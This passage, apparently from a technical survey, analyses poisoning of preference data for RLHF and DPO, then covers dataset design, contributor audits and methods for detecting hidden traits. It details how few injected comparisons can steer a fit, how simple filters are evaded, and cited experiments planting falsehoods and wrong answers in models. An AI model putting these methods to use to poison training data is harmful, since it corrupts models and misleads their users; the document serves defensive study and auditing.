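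The first section's dataset has 100 comparisons at $(1,1)$ and 100 at $(1,-1)$. For the target $(-1,2)$ and $\lambda = 1$, $g$ is about $(-91, 92)$, and the adversary must add 991 comparisons. Flipping about 90 existing labels would have nearly the same effect. Adding takes more comparisons because the 95 honest labels that favour the first response in $(1,-1)$ pairs remain in the dataset. At the target, labellers would choose the first response in a $(1,-1)$ pair only 5 percent of the time, so an adversary who added only $(1,-1)$ comparisons would need about twenty opposing labels for each of those 95. Choosing $z$ well roughly halves the number of comparisons the adversary must add.

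Existing comparisons don't constrain the fit in a direction they don't cover. If all of them had $z = (1,1)$, moving the fit to about $(-1,2)$ would change no prediction on them, so the adversary would have to overcome only the penalty. That takes 17 added comparisons, whether the dataset contains a thousand honest ones or a million. The adversary therefore needs the fewest added comparisons to steer the fit in a direction that honest data fail to identify.

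### Bounds for two-stage learning and DPO

Nika and colleagues give bounds for three learners. Two fit a reward and then optimise a policy, one with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy and one without. The third uses DPO. The table gives the bounds for single responses rather than longer trajectories, taking $c = 0.2785$ and ignoring rounding.

| Learner | Added comparisons, no existing data | Added comparisons, $\bar n$ existing |
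|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, no drift penalty | At most $\lambda R^2/c$ | At most $(2\bar n + \lambda)(R^2 + R\lVert\bar\theta\rVert)/c$ |
| Two-stage, drift penalty | At most $\lambda\lVert\theta'\rVert^2/c$ | At most $(\lambda\lVert\theta'\rVert^2 + 2\bar n\lVert\theta'\rVert)/c$ |
| DPO | $\lambda D^2/c$, as an upper and a lower bound | At least $\lambda D^2/c - \bar n$ |

The first row assumes that the target policy always picks the same response to a given prompt. $R$ is an upper bound on the parameter norm needed to make each of those responses win by a chosen margin, and $\bar\theta$ is the clean fit. The other two rows assume log-linear target and reference policies, and the second row also requires reward features that can express the target.

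$D$ is the distance from the reference policy's parameter to the nearest parameter within a set tolerance of the target. The upper and lower bounds for DPO use different tolerances, so they don't quite match. With existing data, the upper bound for DPO grows in proportion to $\beta\bar n + \lambda$.

All the results assume that the learner exactly minimises a penalised loss. For DPO, this means adding a penalty on the distance from the reference parameter, which the original method doesn't have.

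In the example with 200 honest comparisons, the second row gives an upper limit of about 3,230, while the exact answer is 991. The lower bound for DPO is much less informative. It subtracts $\bar n$ because the proof allows for the adversary's best case, in which the existing comparisons are already part of an ideal attack. If we treat the example as DPO with $\beta = 1$ and a reference parameter of zero, the bound is $18 - 200 = -182$, which rules nothing out because it is negative.

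Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to steer, relative to two-stage learning, as the target moves away from the reference policy. They compare a lower bound for DPO with an upper bound for two-stage learning, so the result is informative only if the lower bound is positive. With $\lambda = 1$ and 10,000 existing comparisons, the lower bound is positive only if $D$ exceeds about 53.

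The size of DPO's advantage also depends on how one scales the penalties. If both learners use the same features, the reward parameter that produces the target policy is $\beta$ times the difference between the target and reference parameters. With no existing data and no tolerance, DPO then needs $1/\beta^2$ times as many added comparisons as the other learner, or 100 times as many when $\beta = 0.1$. But this result uses the same $\lambda$ for both learners, even though their penalties apply to different quantities. In units of reward, DPO's penalty is $1/\beta^2$ times as strong. If a developer matched the two penalties in those units, the learners would be equally easy to steer. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that DPO itself resists this kind of attack.

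### Can the adversary find the right responses?

All of these attacks need response pairs with suitable feature differences. Nika and colleagues assume that the adversary can find a pair for any $z$. Liu and Zhu likewise let the teacher build any training item, and leave aside teachers who must select from a fixed pool.

Taken literally, the assumption makes the adversary unrealistically powerful. In the example with 200 honest comparisons, adding a single comparison with $z \approx (-136, 44)$ can bring the fit to a tiny multiple of $(-1,2)$, which is enough to control every ranking. The adversary would need a response about 136 units less accurate and 44 units longer than the alternative, and would have to label it as preferred. The adversary would also need to hit $z$ almost exactly, because the fit is so close to zero that an error of one unit could change the ranking.

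Limits on the features rule this out. If no difference can be longer than $L$, the adversary needs at least $\lVert g\rVert/L$ comparisons, because each difference is multiplied by a weight below 1. In the example, if the added differences can be no longer than the existing ones, getting the same ranking takes about 100 comparisons, or a third of the combined dataset. Nika and colleagues limit feature vectors to length 1 and add a condition that, for single responses, requires a target parameter at least 0.64 long. But the lemma behind this condition covers only differences that point along the target. With existing data, the differences must point along $g$ and may have to be longer.

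However, the adversary doesn't need to realise every $z$. Since it also sets the labels, it can use any differences whose span contains $g$, though it will usually need more comparisons. With an empty dataset and $\lambda = 1$, 34 comparisons that all have $z = (1,1)$ or $z = (1,-1)$ bring the fit to about $(-0.98, 2.03)$. If the adversary could choose any $z$, it would still need 18.

For natural text, nobody has shown how much of the feature space an adversary can reach. Text is discrete, and its features tend to be correlated. For example, a more accurate answer is often longer. An ordinary user has even less control. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) study users who can write prompts and rate the answers but can't write the answers. Such users can reinforce only responses the model is already likely to produce, so the only feature differences available to them are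 those between such responses.

The adversary may not know the learner's features either. If it chooses the pairs using a different model, each realised difference contains an error. Independent errors partly cancel when the pulls are summed, but an error shared by all the pairs moves the fit in a direction the adversary did not intend. Even a perfect copy of the starting model gives the features only as they are before training changes them.

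Filtering is another obstacle, but simple filters are weak. Removing duplicates would catch 18 identical comparisons, but the comparisons don't have to be identical. Only the component of each difference along the target counts towards the minimum in Liu and Zhu's proof, so the other components can vary as long as they cancel in the sum. Discarding labels that a trusted reward model finds implausible might not help either, because even the true parameter gives each of the 18 labels a probability of 0.28. Having new labellers judge the pairs would be far more effective, because they would agree with only about 5 of the 18 labels.

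### Experiments with injected comparisons

Experiments on real models show that small shares of injected data can have large effects, mostly when the adversary has more access than an ordinary user. To test how much preference training could change a model's knowledge, Hillel and colleagues inserted false statements directly into the training data, as 10 percent of its 2,000 examples. They trained Zephyr-7B mainly with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from approvals and disapprovals of single responses. The model then chose the injected falsehood in 97 percent of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93 percent of open-ended ones. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what a user without access to the training data could achieve.

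They also cite a 2025 finding by Souly and others that the success of poisoning depends on the number of malicious examples, not their share of the data. In the linear model, this is true only for targets that the honest data do not determine. An invented animal, one of the subjects Hillel and colleagues used, is such a target because ordinary feedback contains nothing about it. Reversing a preference that many honest comparisons support should take more malicious examples as the dataset grows.

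A learner can absorb the injected preferences without fully adopting the behaviour the attacker intended. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained a Pythia model and a Qwen model with DPO on a public dataset with 10 percent of its pairs poisoned. The Pythia model gave the injected response a higher probability than its rival for 6.5 percent of prompts before training and 98.7 percent afterwards. For the Qwen model, the share rose from 1.3 to 99.6 percent. Yet the models produced the attacker's kind of response on new prompts much less consistently. The paper suggests that this is because DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, which does not require making it likely overall. This gap cannot arise in the theory of Nika and colleagues, because in a log-linear policy the fitted parameter determines the probability of every response.

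An adversary can control features more finely with images than with text, because slight changes to pixels need not change what people see. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, used this to steer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Their adversary has the public weights of the starting model and contributes 2 to 5 percent of the preference pairs. The prompts, responses and labels in these pairs are all correct for the pictures as people see them, and the adversary makes only barely visible changes to the images. The adversary wants the trained model to give a particular wrong answer about new, unaltered images.

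The table gives the share of those images on which a two-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the wrong answer. The adversary supplied 5 percent of the data for car colours and 2 percent for the other two tasks.

| What the adversary did | Confuse two politicians | Call red cars blue | Call red traffic lights green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised image changes, correct labels | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
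| Unaltered images, swapped labels | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| Random image changes, correct labels | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Matched features of the image encoder, correct labels | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The optimised changes worked about as well as false labels. The model's accuracy on ordinary images from the same tasks stayed between 86 and 98 percent, and its general performance hardly changed. Larger models were not consistently safer. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model was easier to mislead about car colours (86 percent) but harder to mislead about traffic lights.

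In the last row, attacks mostly failed when they altered an image to resemble another in the features of the image encoder, which is only the first part of the model. The successful attack used the gradient of the whole model, which plays the role of $z$ when the reward gap is nonlinear in the weights. An adversary who knows only part of the learner may therefore produce the feature difference it chose and still fail, because it chose the wrong features.

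The labels in the successful attack are honest in the everyday sense that people who look at the pictures would agree with them. But they don't follow the true preference probabilities for the features the learner receives, because the altered pixels change those features without changing human judgement. Having new people judge the pairs would therefore not reveal this attack, although it would expose the 18 false comparisons in the text example.

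## Designing and checking a comparison set

Before paying for labels, a dataset's owner knows the prompts and responses and can compute $z$ for any chosen features. The owner can then check the span condition, estimate from a guessed $\theta$ how precise the fit will be, and choose better pairs. Once the labels arrive, the owner can also refit the model without parts of the data to see how much the result depends on a few comparisons or a few people, though none of these checks proves that the labels are true.

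### Choosing pairs before labelling

Optimal design is the branch of statistics that studies how to allocate a fixed number of measurements to learn as much as possible. Here the design $D$ is the share of labels assigned to each candidate pair, and $\mathcal{I}_D$ is the resulting information matrix per label.

The determinant criterion, or D-optimality, maximises $\det\mathcal{I}_D$. As Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, explain, this minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, the region of plausible parameters. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the criterion to pick which pairs of trajectories to label. It treats all directions of $\theta$ alike, whether or not they affect the final policy. A policy-weighted criterion instead minimises

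$$\mathrm{tr}\big(G\,\mathcal{I}_D^{-1}\big),$$

where the matrix $G$ measures how much an error in each direction would harm the policy.

Suppose the only candidates are $z = (1,1)$ and $z = (1,-1)$. The table gives the best share of labels for $(1,-1)$.

| Criterion | If $\theta^* = (2,-1)$ | If $\theta^* = (2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant | 50% | 50% |
| Both directions matter equally | 68% | 32% |
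| Errors along $(1,1)$ matter nine times as much | 41% | 14% |

The determinant is proportional to the product of the two shares, so an even split always maximizes it here. The weighted criteria assign more labels to the direction where each label carries less information. That direction depends on $\theta^*$, which the labels are meant to estimate. With more candidates than features, the allocation that maximizes the determinant generally depends on $\theta^*$ too.

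Zhao and Jun want a model that predicts the preferred response correctly for every pair. They object that the usual criteria measure only how uncertain each reward gap is, not how far it is from zero. For this purpose, a gap of $0.2 \pm 0.5$ needs more labels because it could have either sign, but a gap of $3 \pm 2$ does not. Their criterion divides the uncertainty of each gap by the gap's true size, so it favours labels that settle near-ties. The true sizes are unknown, so their algorithms choose pairs in stages as labels arrive. A developer who only wants a good policy may waste labels by settling near-ties.

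### Weighting comparisons by what the policy needs

Han and colleagues study a developer who must choose all the pairs in one batch. The developer generates many responses to each prompt, draws $n$ pairs from a design $D$, has them labelled, and trains a policy with DPO. The developer wants to choose the $D$ that gives this policy the highest expected reward, minus the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

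Their main result uses the matrix $\Sigma_D$, the average of $gg^\top$ over the design, where $g$ is the gradient of the implicit reward gap. For a log-linear policy, $g = \beta z$. With enough labels, the shortfall from the best policy is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(G(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\dagger$ denotes a pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions it covers. For log-linear policies, $G(\theta^*)$ is the covariance of the features among responses that the best policy would give to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A direction in which those responses never differ gets no weight. Han and colleagues also prove that no way of estimating the policy from the labels can have an average shortfall below $\beta/(2n)$ times the same trace, where both averages are over a prior distribution for $\theta^*$.

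The bounds therefore match up to constants, but these constants can hide large differences. $\Sigma_D$ omits the factor $\sigma'$ that appears in the information matrix. If a developer stretches $(1,-1)$ to $(4,-4)$ in the running example, the comparison becomes 16 times as informative by this criterion. But the gap rises to 12, so each label actually carries about 1/460 as much information as before. The criterion is safest when all the candidate pairs have moderate gaps.

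To avoid needing $\theta^*$, Han and colleagues substitute $\theta_0$, the parameter of the reference policy. They prove that if $\theta_0$ is close enough to $\theta^*$, the resulting design is within a constant factor of the best one, and this factor approaches 1 as the two parameters converge. In practice the procedure has four steps:

1. Run each prompt and response through the reference model and take the hidden state at the last token as $\phi(x,y)$.
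2. Fit a linear approximation to the model's log-probabilities, which gives $\theta_0$, and use it to estimate $G$.
3. Minimise the trace over the weights on all candidate pairs with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly moves weight towards the pair that would lower the trace fastest.
4. Sample pairs without replacement according to these weights and send them to labellers.

In synthetic tests, the design based on $\theta_0$ did almost as well as one based on $\theta^*$, while choosing responses in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did poorly. In another test, with 12 features and 200 prompts with 16 responses each, the remaining shortfall was 4 to 44 percent smaller than with Dope, a determinant-based method, and 58 to 61 percent smaller than with ActiveDPO. The comparison with ActiveDPO is weaker evidence, because that method normally chooses new pairs as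 training proceeds and here had to choose them all at once.

The language model experiments used simpler baselines. Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive text on IMDb film reviews. In the first test, they used the design to choose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses, while the baseline took the first 175. In the second, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and used the design to choose one pair per prompt, while the baseline took the first two responses. The design gave a better trade-off between reward and drift in both tests, averaged over 30 runs in the first and 80 in the second.

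The largest test trained Pythia-2.8B on either 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's HH data. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses on 500 prompts at each of three sampling temperatures. The model trained on the designed subset had the higher win rate in every case. But the baseline subset was the first comparisons in the pool, so if the pool was not in random order, some of the gain may come from the designed subset covering the pool more evenly. The reference model had also already trained on the preferred responses from the whole training split, so the experiment doesn't show how much labeling the method would save a developer who starts with no labels.

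Other evidence suggests that a careless selection rule improves little on random selection. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested selection in online DPO, where the model keeps generating new responses for a judge to label. Their rule picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps. Across four models with up to seven billion parameters, the rule gave no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs and made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. It helped when training was unstable. With one judge, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across runs, while the rule left accuracy unchanged. Since pairs with large gaps often provide little information, the result is stronger evidence against this rule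 than against optimal design.

### Designs for biased judges

Selecting pairs can also expose biases in a judge that would otherwise cancel out. Suppose an AI judge favours long answers to coding questions and short answers to everything else. In a balanced dataset, the two biases may offset each other and leave the fitted length weight about right, but if the design selects mostly coding questions, the bias towards long answers will inflate the weight.

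Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, build the bias into the design. Human labels follow the usual model, while the judge's log-odds are $z^\top\theta + W^\top a$, where $W$ describes the features that may bias the judge and $a$ is unknown. The information left for $\theta$ is then

$$A - C B^{-1} C^\top,$$

where $A$ is the information about $\theta$ if the bias were known, $B$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how far the two overlap. If the judge's only bias concerns length, its labels can't separate that bias from the human length weight, so information about the weight has to come from human labels.

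On Chatbot Arena data, with 17 judges and 15 labelling budgets, this design lowered a proxy for the policy's loss by 29.1 percent on average, compared with the same design without the adjustment. Both designs used the same final estimator, so the gain comes from the choice of pairs. The gain depends on describing the bias correctly. Du and colleagues show that when $W$ has to be learned from earlier data, errors in $W$ can make the adjusted design perform worse than the unadjusted one.

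### A worked audit

Suppose four contributors have supplied 100 comparisons with the features accuracy and length.

| Contributor | Comparisons | $z$ | Share of information in the weakest direction | Smallest eigenvalue without them | Standard error of length weight without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $(1,1)$ | 5% | 27.4 | 0.67 |
| B | 20 | $(2,2)$ | 9% | 24.4 | 0.67 |
| C | 30 | $(2,1)$ | 19% | 20.0 | 0.75 |
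| D | 10 | $(1,-1)$ | 67% | 9.5 | 0.99 |

The first step is to add up the outer products:

$$M = \sum_i z_i z_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 250 & 170 \\ 170 & 160 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 380.9 and 29.1, so the differences span the plane, but one direction has 13 times the coverage of the other. The eigenvector for 29.1 is about $v = (0.61, -0.79)$, so the least covered direction is the trade-off between accuracy and brevity.

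Next, the owner splits the smaller eigenvalue by contributor. Each comparison adds $(z_i^\top v)^2$, so D's ten comparisons add $10 \times (0.61 + 0.79)^2 \approx 19.7$, or 67 percent of the total. A's forty comparisons add only 1.3.

The owner then removes each contributor in turn and recomputes. Without D, the smallest eigenvalue falls by two thirds. The last column uses the information matrix at a guessed parameter of $(2,-1)$. At that parameter, the standard error of the length weight is 0.62 with all contributors included and 0.99 without D, which is about as large as the weight.

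Removing contributors two at a time is also worthwhile. Without C and D, every remaining difference is parallel to $(1,1)$, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero. By the redundancy condition, one dishonest contributor could therefore make $\theta^*$ impossible to recover, even with unlimited labels.

Suppose D falsifies labels so that only one of the ten favours the more accurate, shorter response, while everyone else's labels match the honest rates. The fit moves from $(2,-1)$ to about $(0.2, 1.2)$, which rewards length. Refitting without D gives $(2,-1)$, and refitting without C gives about $(-0.6, 1.6)$. Each refit matches its remaining labels exactly, so the owner learns that C and D disagree but not which of them to believe. To resolve this, the owner can have other people label more pairs that cover the weak direction.

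Checking every pair of contributors soon takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 contributors make almost 500,000 pairs. Huang and colleagues shorten a similar search for influential votes by starting with the items whose scores are closest and stopping at the first swap they find.

Weak directions also matter in real reward models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, built training sets from UltraFeedback that varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following, which is 0.63 across the full dataset. They generated the labels from a known reward that gave these features weights of 1/4 and 3/4. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent. On pairs where the two features were negatively correlated, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 percent. An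 ordinary held-out test would therefore have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

### What the audit misses

The audit covers only the features that the owner measured. Suppose the more accurate response in every pair also has more bullet points, by the same amount. An audit that included bullet points as a third feature would find an eigenvalue of zero, because the labels can't separate accuracy from formatting, but the two-feature audit would give the same numbers as before. Logit-linear selection works along directions that a list of named features is unlikely to include. An audit of comparisons alone also can't measure how much labellers disagree about a single response; that requires anchor questions.

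Selection by label also can't be detected from the eigenvalues, because $zz^\top$ is the same whichever response won. D could select this way without falsifying any labels. Out of 200 honest labels on pairs with $z = (1,-1)$, about nine or ten would favour the longer, less accurate response, and D could submit nine of those and one of the others. To rule this out, the owner has to record every pair before anyone labels it and account for any that go missing.

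False labels can also distort the fit in directions that the data cover well. If A's labels favour the first response 27 percent of the time instead of 73 percent, the fit moves to about $(2.3,-2.1)$, and one unit of accuracy offsets only 1.1 units of extra length instead of 2, even though A is the least important contributor by the eigenvalues. Refitting without A would reveal this, because the other three contributors agree with one another. Removing a single contributor would not reveal the bias if all four had copied their labels from the same biased AI judge.

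### Random assignment of pairs to labellers

Pairs should be assigned to labellers at random, because a dishonest labeller who can choose their own work can take all the comparisons in a weak direction. In the earlier dataset, with 980 comparisons at $(1,1)$ and 20 at $(1,-1)$, flipping nine of the 20 made the true parameter unrecoverable. A labeller who receives 50 of the 1,000 pairs at random gets one of those 20 on average, and the chance of getting nine or more is below one in a million. Random assignment protects less as more labellers collude, and it doesn't help if the adversary also wrote the pairs.

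*Adversarial Task Allocation* (2017) treats task assignment as a game in which an attacker picks one worker to corrupt. It studies random assignment as the defence when the attacker knows only the assignment policy, and looks for the best fixed assignment when the attacker can see who received which task. The owner should therefore keep the assignments secret.

Random assignment also prevents unintentional distortion. Crowdworkers for the HH-RLHF dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), wrote their own prompts and then chose between the responses, so people who cared about different things judged different material. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated the consequences using a version of this dataset in which every pair has synthetic labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. When each objective appeared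 only with its own type of prompt in training, three kinds of reward model all scored just below 55 percent, where 50 percent is chance, on cases that paired an objective with the other type of prompt. Accuracy rose as the assignment became more random. This is good evidence that random assignment helps a model apply each objective to new prompts, but the simulation did not include an adversary.

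### Recovering a hidden trait from the data

SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), the method that Hu and colleagues used to describe the trait hidden in a selected dataset, needs no list of features. It looks for a written instruction that would make an untrained model fit the data well:

1. Keep the model's weights fixed and put a soft prompt, a block of freely adjustable vectors, where the system prompt normally goes. For preference data, adjust these vectors to minimise the DPO loss.
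2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into text.
3. Build the text one sentence at a time. Sample many continuations, measure the training loss with each one as the system prompt, and keep the best four.

The first test used number sequences written by a model instructed to love a particular animal. SALVE's text named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also turns soft prompts into text did so in 17, and seven methods that search for text in other ways never did. SALVE often worked even on data that did not pass the preference to a student model.

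Hu and colleagues ran SALVE three times with each of five models on the preference data selected to induce flattery or misalignment. A language model read each recovered text and made five guesses about how training on the data would change behaviour, and another model judged whether any guess was right. For almost every model, at least one of the three runs scored well, while randomly chosen preference data scored near zero. The DPO loss depends on which response won, so this check, unlike the eigenvalues, can detect selection by label.

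An owner should run SALVE several times and treat the output as a lead to follow up. The recovered text can include invented details; for example, one prompt about flattery included unrelated material about carbohydrates. A single prompt may also describe only the strongest effect in a dataset. Every dataset in these tests was built to produce some effect, and nobody has measured how often SALVE would find a weak trait in ordinary data or how easily an adversary could evade it.

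### Reweighting pairs to remove a bias

Reweighting the training data can reduce a known flaw in a reward model. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) did this for a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model that was trained on 74,508 Skywork comparisons and favoured long and heavily formatted answers. RM-Bench measures this bias by rewriting the same answers in different styles. The longer or more formatted answer is correct in its Easy pairs and wrong in its Hard pairs.

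The researchers estimate each training pair's susceptibility, which is how much the loss on each part of the benchmark would change if the pair counted for more. To do this, they sample many sets of model weights close to the trained model's and measure how the pair's loss varies with the benchmark losses across these samples. In the linear model, the result approximately matches the deletion formula for finding influential votes. The researchers then solve for the smallest change in the pairs' training weights that would raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss by chosen amounts, reverse the label of any pair whose weight comes out negative, and train a new model.

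One version used three benchmark losses as its target, and the other split these by subject into fifteen losses. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Hard | Normal | Easy | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.4 | 70.6 | 87.6 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three losses | 56.6 | 69.1 | 73.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen losses | 52.6 | 71.2 | 82.0 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

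The three-loss version gained 14.2 points on the Hard pairs and lost 14.0 on the Easy ones. The gain on Hard pairs was 36 points for chat and almost nothing for code. Easy accuracy fell most on safe requests that a model should answer, from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27 because the winning answers were much longer. Restoring the weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44.1 to 13.3 points and kept the gain on the Hard pairs.

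The calculation also gave $z = 0$ for 2,504 pairs whose two responses had become identical because the software cut the text off too early. The researchers removed these pairs.

Here the dataset's owner steers the weights by reversing some of the labels they depend on, 5 percent in the first version and 18 percent in the second. The result is only as good as the benchmark that defines the target. RM-Bench served as both the target and the main test, and the researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither score is fully independent evidence.

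Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, but the three-loss weights also worked on other Gemma 2 models. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2B model and 13.6 points on the 27B model. The gain on Llama 3.1 8B was only 2.8 points, so an owner who changes model families may have to repeat the calculation.
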